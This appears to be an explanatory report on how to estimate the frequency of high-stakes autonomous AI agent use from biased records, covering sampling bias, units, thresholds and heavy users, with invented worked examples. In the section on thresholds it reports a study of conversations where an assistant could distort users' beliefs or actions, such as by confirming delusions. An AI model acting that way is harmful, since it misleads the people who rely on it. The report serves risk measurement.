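# Estimating how often rare high-stakes AI use occurs from biased samples

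## High-stakes contexts and the records used to count them

Many AI systems now run commands, edit files, send messages and spend money on behalf of their users. Most of the time, little can go badly wrong. For example, a programmer who asks for a change to a test file can review the edit and undo it if it is bad. But a similar system, perhaps running the same model, may change the code of a live payment system overnight, with the power to put the change into service while nobody is awake to approve it. A mistake there can charge thousands of customers twice by morning.

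The overnight payment job is a high-stakes context, meaning a situation in which an AI system acts with high autonomy and has permissions that would let an error or misuse do serious harm. It is hard to measure how often such contexts occur because the people who hold records of AI use mostly collected them for other purposes, such as billing customers, improving a product or studying how programmers work.

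### The parts of a high-stakes context

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a compound software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. An agent acts through tools, and each use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email, is a tool call. A turn is everything the agent does from a user's message until it stops. A session is a connected series of turns on one piece of work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions of programmers working with coding agents, containing 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or about 13 prompts per session and 9 tool calls per prompt.

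Studies define terms such as "session" differently. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) uses "session" for one execution of the agent, which most other studies would call a turn, and "task" for the longer conversation. Its 635,886 sessions are therefore not directly comparable with the 18,000 in SWE-chat, which are whole conversations.

Autonomy is the degree to which the system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. Feng and colleagues describe it by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, and treat it as a decision developers make when designing the agent. A count of autonomous use also needs to account for how people handle approval requests, which varies. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved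 at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said the same. An approver who clicks through every request is in practice an observer, so a count based on product settings alone would probably understate autonomy.

Permissions are what the system is technically able to read, change, send or spend. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a slightly wider term, "action space", which covers the agent's tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what an agent is allowed to do from what its user intended it to do. A developer who lets an agent run any shell command so that it can run the tests has also let it delete files. For counting, the technical limit matters more than the intention,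 because errors and misuse depart from the intention. Comparable data on that limit are scarce. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents from two companies and found that the ways users set permissions vary widely.

The stakes of an action are the size of the harm it would cause if it went wrong or somebody misused it. They depend at least as much on the context as on the action. For example, a command that deletes a table is harmless on a practice copy of a database but may put a company out of business if it runs on the live one.

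A high-stakes context requires autonomy, broad permissions and access to something valuable, all at once. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can only use a calculator, so it has autonomy but can affect almost nothing. An agent with full administrator rights on a disposable virtual machine has both autonomy and permissions, but nothing valuable is within its reach. An agent working on the payment system is much less worrying if an engineer reads and approves each change.

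Because all three must be present at once, separate figures for each do not give the share that combines them. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 10% of turns run with high autonomy and 5% have permission to change something valuable. If the two were unrelated, 0.5% of turns would have both, but the same figures are consistent with any overlap from zero to 5%. Independence also does not look like a safe assumption. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from volunteers, but they suggest a larger overlap than multiplying the two shares would give.

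### Why the frequency matters

The frequency is one of three numbers whose product gives the expected amount of harm:

expected harmful events = amount of use × share of use in high-stakes contexts × rate of harmful action within those contexts

Suppose, again with invented figures, that agents complete one billion turns in a month, that 0.4% of these fall in high-stakes contexts, and that one in 100,000 of the high-stakes turns does serious harm. That gives 1,000,000,000 × 0.004 × 0.00001 = 40 harmful events a month. All three factors have to use the same unit, here the turn. Tests of how models behave help estimate the rate of harm, while records of use help estimate the share of turns that are high-stakes. An error in that share changes the result by the same proportion.

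### The kinds of record

The richest records are a company's logs of its own product. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used the logs of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, to link each user's threads, turns and running time, and to measure how many agents one person had working at once. Such logs don't cover rival products or a colleague's later review of the agent's work. Privacy limits restrict them further. Researchers used automated classifiers instead of reading the messages themselves, and the estimates of task length came from a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose holders had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. Those estimates exclude business accounts, where one would expect to find work on payment systems.

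Model companies also hold logs of API traffic, the requests that customers' software sends to the model. These logs cover a far greater variety of uses than any single product, but they record requests separately. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed tool calls one at a time because there was no reliable way to join requests into sessions. Analysts often can't tell from a request whether a person will review the result or whether the activity is a test.

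Model marketplaces sell access to many companies' models through one channel, so their records can link one customer's use across competitors. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace with more than 400 models and about 2% of the world's consumption of tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. By its measure, the share of tokens in responses that end in a tool call rose from 0.3% in January 2025 to 76.8% in September 2026. This measure does not distinguish reading a file from sending a payment. Johnston and colleagues rightly call tool use an imperfect proxy for agency, since 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT, which they class as a conversational product, also used a tool.

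Download counts show which tools developers install for their agents, regardless of which company's model the agents run on. They measure use less directly because they count installations, not tool calls, as Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?*. One installation may lead to a single call or to a million, and the count doesn't show whether a user supervised the agent or which system the tool connected to.

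Transcripts, whether developers donate them or leave them in public, contain the steps themselves. Baumann and colleagues have full prompts and tool calls from developers who chose to install a logging program, whom they describe as early adopters. Richards and colleagues gathered 28.5 million tool calls, including failures, from 40,565 public repositories (shared project folders) on the code-hosting site GitHub, without needing developers to opt in. But 98.8% of the recorded runs came from one agent, GitHub's own Copilot, and the dataset excludes private repositories and agents running on a developer's own machine. Each run also takes place in a fresh sandbox (an isolated environment), and the agent typically submits its work as a proposed change. The overnight payment job would probably not appear in either dataset.

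Surveys can link a person's work setting, the autonomy they grant and the care they take over approvals, which the logs record separately. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 38.4% of the developers worked on live production systems. But surveys don't count actions. A developer who "often" approves without looking may do so three times a week or three hundred, and the answers are impressions, not observed behaviour. Wu and colleagues also relied on volunteers, whom they recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey site, and only 203 of 583 responses remained after screening. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Their results help explain why people grant permissions but give little indication of how many turns run under them.

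### Bias and random error

The target population is all the AI use someone wants to make a claim about, whether or not anyone recorded it. The sample is the part someone examined, and coverage is the share of the target population that had any chance of entering the sample. The base rate is the true share of the target population that falls in the category being counted.

In the invented month of one billion turns, 800 million pass through one provider, and 0.3% of them are high-stakes. The other 200 million run elsewhere, and 0.8% of those are high-stakes. The total is 4 million high-stakes turns (2.4 million plus 1.6 million), a base rate of 0.4%. A researcher who can draw only on the provider's logs has a coverage of 80%. The table shows what that researcher would find on average with random samples of three sizes and no labelling mistakes.

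| Turns sampled | High-stakes turns found | Estimated share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 0.3% | 0.19% to 0.41% |
| 100,000 | 300 | 0.3% | 0.27% to 0.33% |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 0.3% | 0.29% to 0.31% |

Random error is chance variation between samples. Another sample of 10,000 might contain 24 high-stakes turns, or 37. A 95% confidence interval indicates the size of this variation. The procedure used to calculate it would produce a range containing the true value in about 95% of many repeated samples. For a share p found in n independent draws, a common approximation is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), so a sample a hundred times larger gives an interval a tenth as wide.

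Bias is error that keeps the same direction however often the sampling is repeated. Here it is 0.3% minus 0.4%, or minus 0.1 percentage points, in every row. The interval estimates the provider's rate of 0.3%, and its formula doesn't include the 200 million turns outside the provider's 800 million. The smallest sample's interval happens to include 0.4%, but the two larger samples' intervals exclude it, more decisively as the sample grows. Reading all 800 million turns would remove the random error but leave the estimate at 0.3%, which would put the expected harmful events at 30 a month instead of 40.

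Even large, carefully run surveys can be badly biased. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared surveys of first-dose COVID-19 vaccination with official figures. One survey, which Facebook helped to run, had about 250,000 responses a week and a tiny margin of error, but its estimate was 17 percentage points too high by May 2021. A properly sampled panel of about 1,000 people stayed close to the official figures. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found the same pattern in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was off by 37 points on average, compared with 14 for a survey with 2,700. Researchers could detect the bias in these surveys because governments counted the doses, but there is no official count of high-stakes AI use.

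Four problems in particular distort estimates of how often high-stakes use occurs. A few heavy users can account for so much of the activity that the estimate depends on whether the sample includes them. Records from one provider leave out use of other providers' systems, which may be high-stakes more or less often. Classifiers, which automatically label turns as high-stakes or ordinary, can raise more false alarms than there are real cases when the category is rare. At a base rate of 0.4%, a classifier that wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary turns raises about ten false alarms per thousand turns, against four real cases. The contexts in which the most harm is possible may be too rare to appear in the sample, so estimating their frequency requires extrapolating beyond the most extreme cases on record.

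## What "how often" means: units and thresholds

A frequency is undefined until someone specifies the unit to count, the threshold for including a case, and the time period. "Agents work in high-stakes contexts 0.4% of the time" could refer to tool calls, sessions or people, over a day or a year, with a strict or loose definition of serious harm. These choices can change the result by a factor of ten or more even when the activity is the same, so two published figures can differ widely without contradicting each other.

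### Anthropic's sample of tool calls

For its February 2026 study, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API traffic and had its model Claude label each one. Claude could use the instructions and conversation that preceded the call. It scored risk from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (could cause substantial harm). It scored autonomy on the same scale, from 1 (the agent appears to follow explicit human instructions) to 10 (the agent operates independently).

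By Claude's labels, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the calls appeared to take irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic grouped similar calls into clusters and plotted each cluster by its average risk and autonomy. It described the corner where both are high as "sparsely populated but not empty".

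These figures are all shares of tool calls at one provider in late 2025 and early 2026. They are based on what each call appeared to do. Anthropic could not check whether a trade Claude ordered went through, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were tests.

None of them measures how often high-stakes contexts occur, either. Irreversibility probably comes closest, but most emails to customers can't do serious harm, even though they can't be unsent. And an agent that charges thousands of people twice overnight does real damage even if the company can refund them all.

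### Calls, sessions and people

Sampling by tool call gives longer sessions more weight. A session with 1,000 calls has a hundred times as many chances of entering the sample as a session with 10. Statisticians call this length bias. Anthropic lists it among the study's limitations, noting that software work with many repeated file edits is over-represented relative to deployments that need only a few actions.

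The effect can be very large. In the following invented example, 1% of sessions are highly autonomous, and they are also long.

| Type of session | Sessions | Calls in each | Total calls | Share of sessions | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 990 | 10 | 9,900 | 99% | 49.7% |
| High-autonomy | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 50.3% |

"1% of agent use is highly autonomous" and "half of agent use is highly autonomous" are both correct descriptions of this table. In general, if a share p of sessions belongs to the category, and sessions inside and outside it average L₁ and L₀ calls, then

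share of calls = p × L₁ / (p × L₁ + (1 − p) × L₀)

An analyst who knows the length of each session can correct the bias by weighting each sampled call by one divided by the number of calls in its session. A random sample of 199 calls from the table would contain about 100 from long sessions and 99 from short ones. After weighting, the long-session calls count as 100/1,000 = 0.1 and the short-session calls as 99/10 = 9.9. The category's share of sessions is then 0.1 out of 10, or 1%. Anthropic could not make this correction for its API data because calls there are not linked into sessions.

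Length bias can also make a category look smaller than it is. An agent that makes a payment in two or three calls adds very little to a sample of calls. Software engineering made up nearly half of Anthropic's sample. If agents in finance or customer service typically finish their work in fewer calls, they make up a larger share of sessions than of calls.

When a single call is enough to put a whole session in the category, a low rate per call can mean a high rate per session. Suppose every session has exactly 100 calls (the coding sessions in SWE-chat averaged about 110) and 0.8% of all calls are irreversible. If the irreversible calls are concentrated in sessions made up entirely of such calls, only 0.8% of sessions have one. If no session has more than one, 80% of sessions do. If they fall at random, the share is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*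 (2026) raises the same problem for oversight, where checking every tool call may still miss the one that matters among hundreds.

Publications rarely report the same category in two units, but OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) does. It covers distress among chatbot users, which is very different from the use of agents with permissions, but the counting works the same way. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages and among 0.07% of users active in a given week. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of users. The share of users is five to seven times the share of messages because one matching message is enough to count a person, however many ordinary messages they also sent.

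A third pair of figures, on suicide, is 0.05% of messages and 0.15% of users, but the two differ in definition as well as unit. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The threefold difference therefore can't be attributed to the unit alone.

The time period matters most when the unit is a person. Suppose the same people use ChatGPT in each of four weeks, and 0.07% of them show signs of psychosis or mania each week. The share of people who show signs at any point in the four weeks is 0.07% if they are the same people every week, and 0.28% if nobody shows them in more than one week. The share of messages is the same in both cases.

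Other measures of agent use differ in similar ways. In Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, about one turn in a thousand ran for longer than 42 minutes. *AI Agent Autonomy* (jellyfishresearch), a software vendor's newsletter, measured Claude Code sessions instead and found that the longest 0.1% ran for more than an hour. The two figures come from different users, but the session figure would probably be higher even if they didn't, because a session can contain several turns. A later Anthropic report on Claude Code analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. A percentage of those sessions can't be compared with a percentage of API calls unless we know how many calls the sessions contain.

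In Stein's data on agent tools, the share of each type of tool depends on whether published tools are counted once each or weighted by downloads. Tools that change something outside the agent, which Stein calls action tools, are 36.0% of published tools but 64.8% of downloads. Tools that give access to an open-ended environment, such as a web browser or a whole computer, are 14.3% of published tools but 45.4% of downloads. Part of the difference may arise because Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 tool packages to download records.

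### Choosing a unit

The right unit depends on what the number is for. The tool call is the natural unit for estimating exposure to error if each call carries its own small chance of a slip, such as a wrong file path. A session with 1,000 calls then has 1,000 chances to go wrong. But some errors affect the whole session. If an agent mistakes the live database for the practice copy, the next 500 calls may all follow from that one mistake. The session is the better unit for such errors, and multiplying a per-session error rate by the number of calls would greatly overstate the expected harm.

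To find out how many organisations a new rule would reach, a regulator needs a count of deployments, meaning agents that an organisation has set up and keeps running. The number of tool calls is a poor substitute, because one busy deployment may produce more calls than a hundred quiet ones, each of which may need an inspection.

Counting the people affected is harder still. A count of users includes only the people who hand control to an agent, but the harm often falls on others. One engineer starts the overnight payment job, and the thousands of customers whose cards it can charge do not appear as users in the provider's logs. Counting them requires information about the system the agent works on.

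### From separate rates to a joint rate

Like separate shares for autonomy and permissions, Anthropic's separate rates for irreversibility and human involvement only set limits on the share of calls that combine them. If 73% of calls have some human involvement, 27% have none. For any two rates a and b, the limits are

larger of 0 and (a + b − 100%) ≤ joint share ≤ smaller of a and b

With a = 0.8% and b = 27%, the joint share could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8%. This means a human may have been involved in anywhere from none to all of the roughly 8,000 irreversible calls in the sample.

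If the two conditions were independent, the joint share would be 0.8% × 27%, or about 0.22%, which is roughly 2,200 calls. But there are reasons to expect them to be dependent, some implying a higher joint share and others a lower one.

Products often ask for approval before steps that are hard to undo. At Feng and colleagues' "approver" level of autonomy, the agent consults the user only in risky or pre-specified situations. In such a product, a human is more likely to be present for an irreversible call than for an ordinary one, so the share of calls that are both irreversible and made without a human present falls below 0.22%.

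Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones. If complex tasks include more irreversible steps, the share of calls that are both irreversible and without human involvement rises. Some automated work is designed to meet both conditions. In one of Anthropic's clusters, with an average autonomy of 7.6, agents automatically send meeting reminders to participants. Nobody can unsend those reminders, although the harm from a wrong one is small.

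The 27% is probably too low. In Anthropic's manual checks, Claude was nearly always correct when it found no human involved, but it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. If the true share without a human were 40%, the estimated share of calls that are both irreversible and made without a human would rise from 0.22% to 0.32%, assuming the two are independent. The upper limit would stay at 0.8%, the share of all calls that are irreversible.

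When both conditions are common, the lower limit on their overlap can rise above zero. In Stein's data, 64.8% of downloads are of action tools and 45.4% are of tools for open-ended environments, so between 10.2% and 45.4% must be of tools that are both. Stein labelled every tool on both dimensions and could count the overlap directly. The same is possible for any sample in which each call has both labels. Cross-tabulating irreversibility and human involvement would replace the range of 0 to 0.8% with a single number.

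Some definitions require only one of the conditions. Stanford University's guidance for staff rates an AI system as high-risk if it meets any of several criteria, such as acting on sensitive data, working across the university's main record systems without human oversight, or taking actions that are hard or impossible to reverse. This is a sensible rule for deciding which systems to review, since it errs towards caution, but it produces a much higher count than a definition that requires both conditions. Between 27% and 27.8% of Anthropic's tool calls were either irreversible or without a human, at least 33 times the share that were both.

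### Where the threshold falls

Risk and autonomy come in degrees, so someone has to decide how much of each is enough to count. This threshold matters a great deal for a rare category because there are usually far more cases just below it than above it. The table uses invented risk scores for one million tool calls.

| Threshold | Calls at or above it | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20,000 | 2% |
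| 7 | 6,000 | 0.6% |
| 8 | 1,500 | 0.15% |
| 9 | 300 | 0.03% |

Each one-point change in the threshold changes the category's size by a factor of three to five. The same change would matter much less for a common category, where moving the threshold from 2 to 3 might reduce the share from 60% to 45%.

A slightly stricter or more lenient scorer has the same effect as a shift in the threshold. Anthropic relied on Claude's general judgement instead of defining rigid criteria for each score, and it treats the scores as useful for comparing actions with each other, not as absolute measurements. This is a reasonable way to find the riskier clusters, but "the share of calls with a risk of 8 or more" would have no stable meaning. If a newer model rated everything one point higher, that share would grow several-fold with no change in what agents were doing.

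Real data on another rare category show how steep the drop can be. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which an AI assistant could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They had Claude grade 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Anthropic's Claude.ai as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe". For beliefs, leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion is severe.

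Severe distortion of beliefs was possible in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In Anthropic's summary of the study, the figure for actions was one in 6,000, and mild cases of each kind occurred in between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations. Mild cases were therefore around 20 times as common as severe ones for beliefs, and around 100 times as common for actions. The same week of data gives a rate below one in a thousand for severe cases and above one in a hundred for mild cases, which are two grades lower. Over 95% of Claude's grades were within one level of a human's, but a one-level difference can move a case across a threshold.

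Thresholds on simple counts also cause problems. GitKraken's *Agent Autonomy Score* rates developers partly by how many of their sessions include at least ten tool uses. The company describes ten as a rule of thumb, and a developer who runs sessions with nine tool uses all day gets a lower score than one who occasionally runs a session with ten.

### What averages hide

Stein counts a tool as high-stakes if the occupation it supports scores above 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores come from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, and are based on workers' answers about how their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. Because the score measures the occupation rather than the tool's action, a tool that deletes a company's customer records could get the same score as one that corrects a spelling mistake in them if both support the same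 job.

Cluster averages can also hide rare high-risk calls. Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 tool calls, of which 990 have a risk score of 2 and ten have a risk score of 9. The average is 2.07, so the cluster appears among the harmless ones on a chart, even though ten of its calls could do serious harm.

A cluster's average risk score limits the share of its calls that can be high-risk. Since no score is below 1, at most (m − 1)/(t − 1) of the calls in a cluster with average m can score t or more. Anthropic's cluster for deploying bug fixes to live web applications has an average risk of 3.6, so anywhere from none to 37% (2.6/7) of its calls could have a risk of 8 or more. For the cluster of autonomous cryptocurrency trades, with an average risk of 2.2, the upper limit is 17%.

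Averaging two scores separately also hides whether the same calls score high on both. Suppose half the calls in a cluster have a risk of 9 and an autonomy of 2, and the other half have a risk of 1 and an autonomy of 8. Both averages are 5, and no call is high on both scores. If the two halves swapped autonomy scores, the averages and the cluster's point on the chart would stay the same, but half the calls would be high on both.

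Anthropic's "sparsely populated" corner doesn't translate into a percentage of tool calls, because the phrase describes how many clusters have high averages, and clusters vary in size. Calls that score high on both measures may also sit in clusters with modest averages, or in clusters that Anthropic left out because too few customers contributed to them.

The average rate over all use can differ greatly from the rate for any one kind of use. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software development. The overall rate was low partly because software accounted for about 40% of all conversations. If people had used Claude less for programming, the overall rate would have risen without any change in the other conversations.

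Counting individual calls before grouping them avoids most of these problems. A provider that has scored every sampled call could publish, for each field of use, how many scored at least 6 on both risk and autonomy, then at least 7, then at least 8. Readers could then choose their own threshold and see how much the answer depends on it.

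## How concentrated agentic use is in a few heavy users

Agentic use is very uneven across users. In one popular coding tool, a tenth of the users consume nearly two thirds of the tokens. A sample of tool calls therefore mostly captures the habits of these heavy users, who would make up only about a tenth of a random sample of users. If they work differently from everyone else, the two samples will give different frequencies for high-stakes contexts.

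People who are heavy users by one measure are not always heavy users by another. Some send an agent many messages, some send a few that each set off a long chain of actions, and some run several agents at once.

### Coding agents

Hollick reported in *The asymmetry of token consumption* that the top 10% of users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, accounted for nearly two thirds of all tokens over four weeks in 2026. If the share was 65%, the average user in the top 10% consumed about 17 times as many tokens as the average user in the other 90%.

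The number of tokens an agent uses is only loosely related to the number of actions it takes. The agent's software resends the earlier conversation to the model with each new call, so a call late in a long session can use many times as many tokens as the first.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues, in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, counted both tokens and tool calls in a sample of GitHub Copilot records from 3.2 million users in the United States during the first week of June 2026. In 7.8% of sessions, the conversation grew so long that the software had to summarise it. Those sessions consumed 44.2% of all tokens and made 38.9% of all tool calls. Counting tokens therefore slightly overstates how concentrated actions are. The average long session made about 7.5 times as many tool calls as the average other session.

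The median Copilot user had 11 turns in the week, and the user at the 90th percentile had 74. The mean was about 30 (95.1 million turns divided by the number of users), nearly three times the median. The most active tenth of users had at least 74 turns each, so together they made at least 25% of the total (10% × 74/29.7). Their share could exceed 80% if everyone else had as few turns as the percentiles allow. The less active half of users made at most 19% of the total.

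The gap is wider in prompt tokens (the text the model reads) than in turns. The median user consumed 3.2 million prompt tokens and the user at the 90th percentile consumed 38 million, a twelvefold difference, compared with a sevenfold difference in turns.

Session length looks even more uneven, partly because the clock keeps running while the user is away. The mean Copilot session lasted 62.6 minutes, 14.9 times the median of 4.2 minutes. In the median session with more than one turn, the user's idle time made up 80% of the total. The mean number of tool calls per session, 43.6, was only 3.4 times the median. Measuring agentic use in hours of session time would therefore give great weight to sessions that people had left open.

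Liu and colleagues also sorted users into five types by which tools they used and how much they used them. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it. Since those two columns are medians, the product is only a rough guide to each type's total.

| Type of user | Share of users | Turns in the week | Tool calls per turn | Approximate tool calls in the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
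| Readers (mostly searching and reading code) | 41.7% | 6 | 4.8 | 29 |
| Coders (reading, editing and running code) | 30.4% | 50 | 6.2 | 310 |
| Terminal users (mostly running commands) | 11.0% | 7 | 4.0 | 28 |
| Deep-loop users (long chains of actions) | 9.2% | 6 | 20.0 | 120 |
| Chat-only users | 7.6% | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Deep-loop users had no more turns than readers, but each of their messages set off about four times as many actions. Coders made more tool calls overall, but in much shorter chains. Someone who looked for highly autonomous use among the people with the most turns would therefore find mainly coders and miss many deep-loop users.

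A long chain of actions can result from repeated failures rather than ambitious delegation. In 9.1% of Copilot turns, the agent repeatedly retried after a command or build failed, and the median such turn involved 36 model calls. The records include each tool call's name, timing and success, but not whether the user approved it, so a user could have approved all 20 actions between two messages or none of them.

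OpenAI's data on its agent Codex show a similar concentration when people who use an agent at all are compared with people who mostly chat. Johnston and colleagues looked at everyone who used Codex or ChatGPT in the 28 days to 11 June 2026. The last column of the table covers only Codex users in the final week.

| Type of account | Users who used Codex | Output tokens that came from Codex | Codex users who never ran agents in parallel |
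|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | under 1% | 16.5% | 63.9% |
| Organisational | 17.3% | 63.3% | 67.4% |
| OpenAI staff | nearly all | 99.8% | 10.7% |

On individual accounts, the average Codex user generated at least 16.5 times as many tokens on Codex alone as the average active user generated on both products combined. Part of this difference probably comes from the product rather than the user, since an agent that writes and rewrites files produces more text per request than a chatbot.

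Codex's apparent share of use depends on how users are weighted. Among engineers with organisational accounts, the average engineer generated 26.8% of their tokens on Codex, but Codex produced 88.3% of the group's total tokens. The first figure counts each engineer equally, including the many who never opened Codex, while the second weights engineers by their output. For legal staff, the two figures were 1.9% and 17.6%.

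Use is uneven even among people with the same employer and the same tools. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the daily total was about 71 agent-hours, or three agents running all day and night. OpenAI is an extreme case because it had no limits on staff use and a company-wide effort to adopt Codex. Running times elsewhere were much lower. But the figures also exclude turns run by automated scripts, which may include the least supervised work.

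Running agents in parallel was also far more common at OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues counted agents as parallel when turns in separate threads overlapped by at least 30 seconds. By this measure, 28.6% of OpenAI staff had five or more agents running at once at some point in the week. Most users outside OpenAI who ran agents in parallel never had more than two running at once. Individual users were slightly more likely than organisational ones to run agents in parallel, perhaps because the few individuals who adopt Codex are unusually keen.

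### Health records and web browsing

Outside programming, staff at Duke University's health system use Scout, a tool that searches a patient's health record and answers questions about it with citations. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users between September 2025 and August 2026. They defined power users as the fifth of users with the most tasks per active day. This group accounted for 59.0% of the tasks and 61.9% of the tokens. Power users averaged about 90 tasks each, compared with 16 for everyone else.

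The fifth of users with the most tasks per active day made 59.0% of the tasks, so the fifth with the most tasks in total must have made at least that share, and probably more. Some of this concentration arises because earlier users had far longer to accumulate tasks, as two thirds of users started in the last 29 days of the 11-month study.

Heavy use on one day also doesn't imply heavy use in general. Among the power users, 12.1% were active on only one day. A one-day sample would have grouped them with clinicians who relied on Scout for months.

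Time matters even more in the data from Comet, Perplexity's web browser with an agent that can fill in forms, send emails and buy things. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, studied millions of Comet's desktop users from 9 July to 22 October 2025. Perplexity released Comet in stages, first to its highest-paying subscribers and some people on a waiting list. This first group was 4.3% of users but made 18.9% of agentic queries, meaning requests that led the agent to control the browser or act in another application. People who got access when Comet opened to everyone on 2 October were 67.4% of users but made 32.7% of the queries.

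The average user in the July group made nine times as many agentic queries as the average user in the October group, but had up to 106 days to make them, compared with at most 21. The difference per day would be less than twofold if everyone had started on the first day they could, and larger if many people in the July group started late. Yang and colleagues excluded business and government accounts. Because the groups are based on when people got access, the figures can't show how much of the activity came from the heaviest users within each group.

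### Autonomy among heavy users

If heavy users also supervise their agents less, their sessions are more likely to meet the autonomy condition for a high-stakes context. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's data on approval settings in its coding agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, in which the agent never asks for permission, in roughly 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

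Anthropic attributes this to experience, but experience and heavy use are nearly the same thing in these data. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged at least about five a day.

The rise doesn't prove that individuals come to trust the agent more. People who found it unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group behind. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the rise may reflect people discovering the setting that turns approvals off, as Anthropic acknowledges. Heavy users' sessions were still about twice as likely to run without approvals, which matters more than the cause when estimating a frequency.

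Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but it only partly offsets the rise in auto-approval. Someone who approves actions one by one can refuse any of them, so they have less need to interrupt. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). These reasons suggest that the user was paying attention, though not necessarily to the risk of harm. About 91% of experienced users' turns had no interruption, either because the user was watching and saw no problem or because nobody was watching.

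Anthropic also did not report how many of the extra interruptions happened in auto-approved sessions, so the higher rate doesn't show whether people were watching those sessions.

A session without user approvals no longer implies that the user chose to work without them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have used an automated check instead by default since 14 August 2026.

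Running agents in parallel is weaker evidence of autonomy, but it limits how closely a person can follow each agent. Hollick found that 86.6% of Cursor's most engaged users (apparently the top 1%) had started a new agent chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the 50th and 90th percentiles. The figures for starting one while at least two others were running were 40.4% and 3.1%.

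Some of this gap comes from how it is measured. Running several agents uses more tokens, which helps put a user among the most engaged. People who open more chats also have more chances to overlap at least once in four weeks. Suppose every new chat has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of starting while another agent is running. Someone who opens 15 chats then has a 26% chance of at least one overlap, and someone who opens 100 has an 87% chance. Those results are close to Hollick's first pair of figures, even though both people have the same chance of overlap per chat. The share of chats that overlap would be a better measure than the share of users who have ever had an overlap.

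Agents also do more on their own when the user is skilled at the task, but skill is not the same as heavy use. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each prompt set off about 12 actions in sessions where the user seemed expert at the task, compared with five where the user seemed a novice. Much of the difference comes from the work itself. After adjusting for factors such as the type and value of the task, each step up the five-point expertise scale added only 9% to the number of actions, or about 41% from bottom to top.

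About 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt, and one in 2,300 averaged more than 500. It is unclear whether a small group of people ran these sessions, because the sample has fewer than two sessions per person on average and the published results don't break the longest chains down by user.

### Accounts, people and permissions

All these studies count accounts or user identifiers rather than people. An engineer with both a personal and a work Codex account would appear as two lighter users in different groups. Colleagues who share a login would appear as one heavy user. Duke's figures are probably the closest to a count of people, because clinicians reach Scout through the hospital's own record system.

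The difference between concentration by account and concentration by person is greatest in API data, where the account holder is often a company with its own customers. Suppose ten companies make 100,000 tool calls in total. Nine make 1,000 each, and the tenth, which provides customer service software to many shops, makes 91,000. By account, the top 10% make 91% of the calls. But if the tenth company serves 9,100 people, each of the others serves 100, and every person accounts for ten calls, then use is perfectly even by person.

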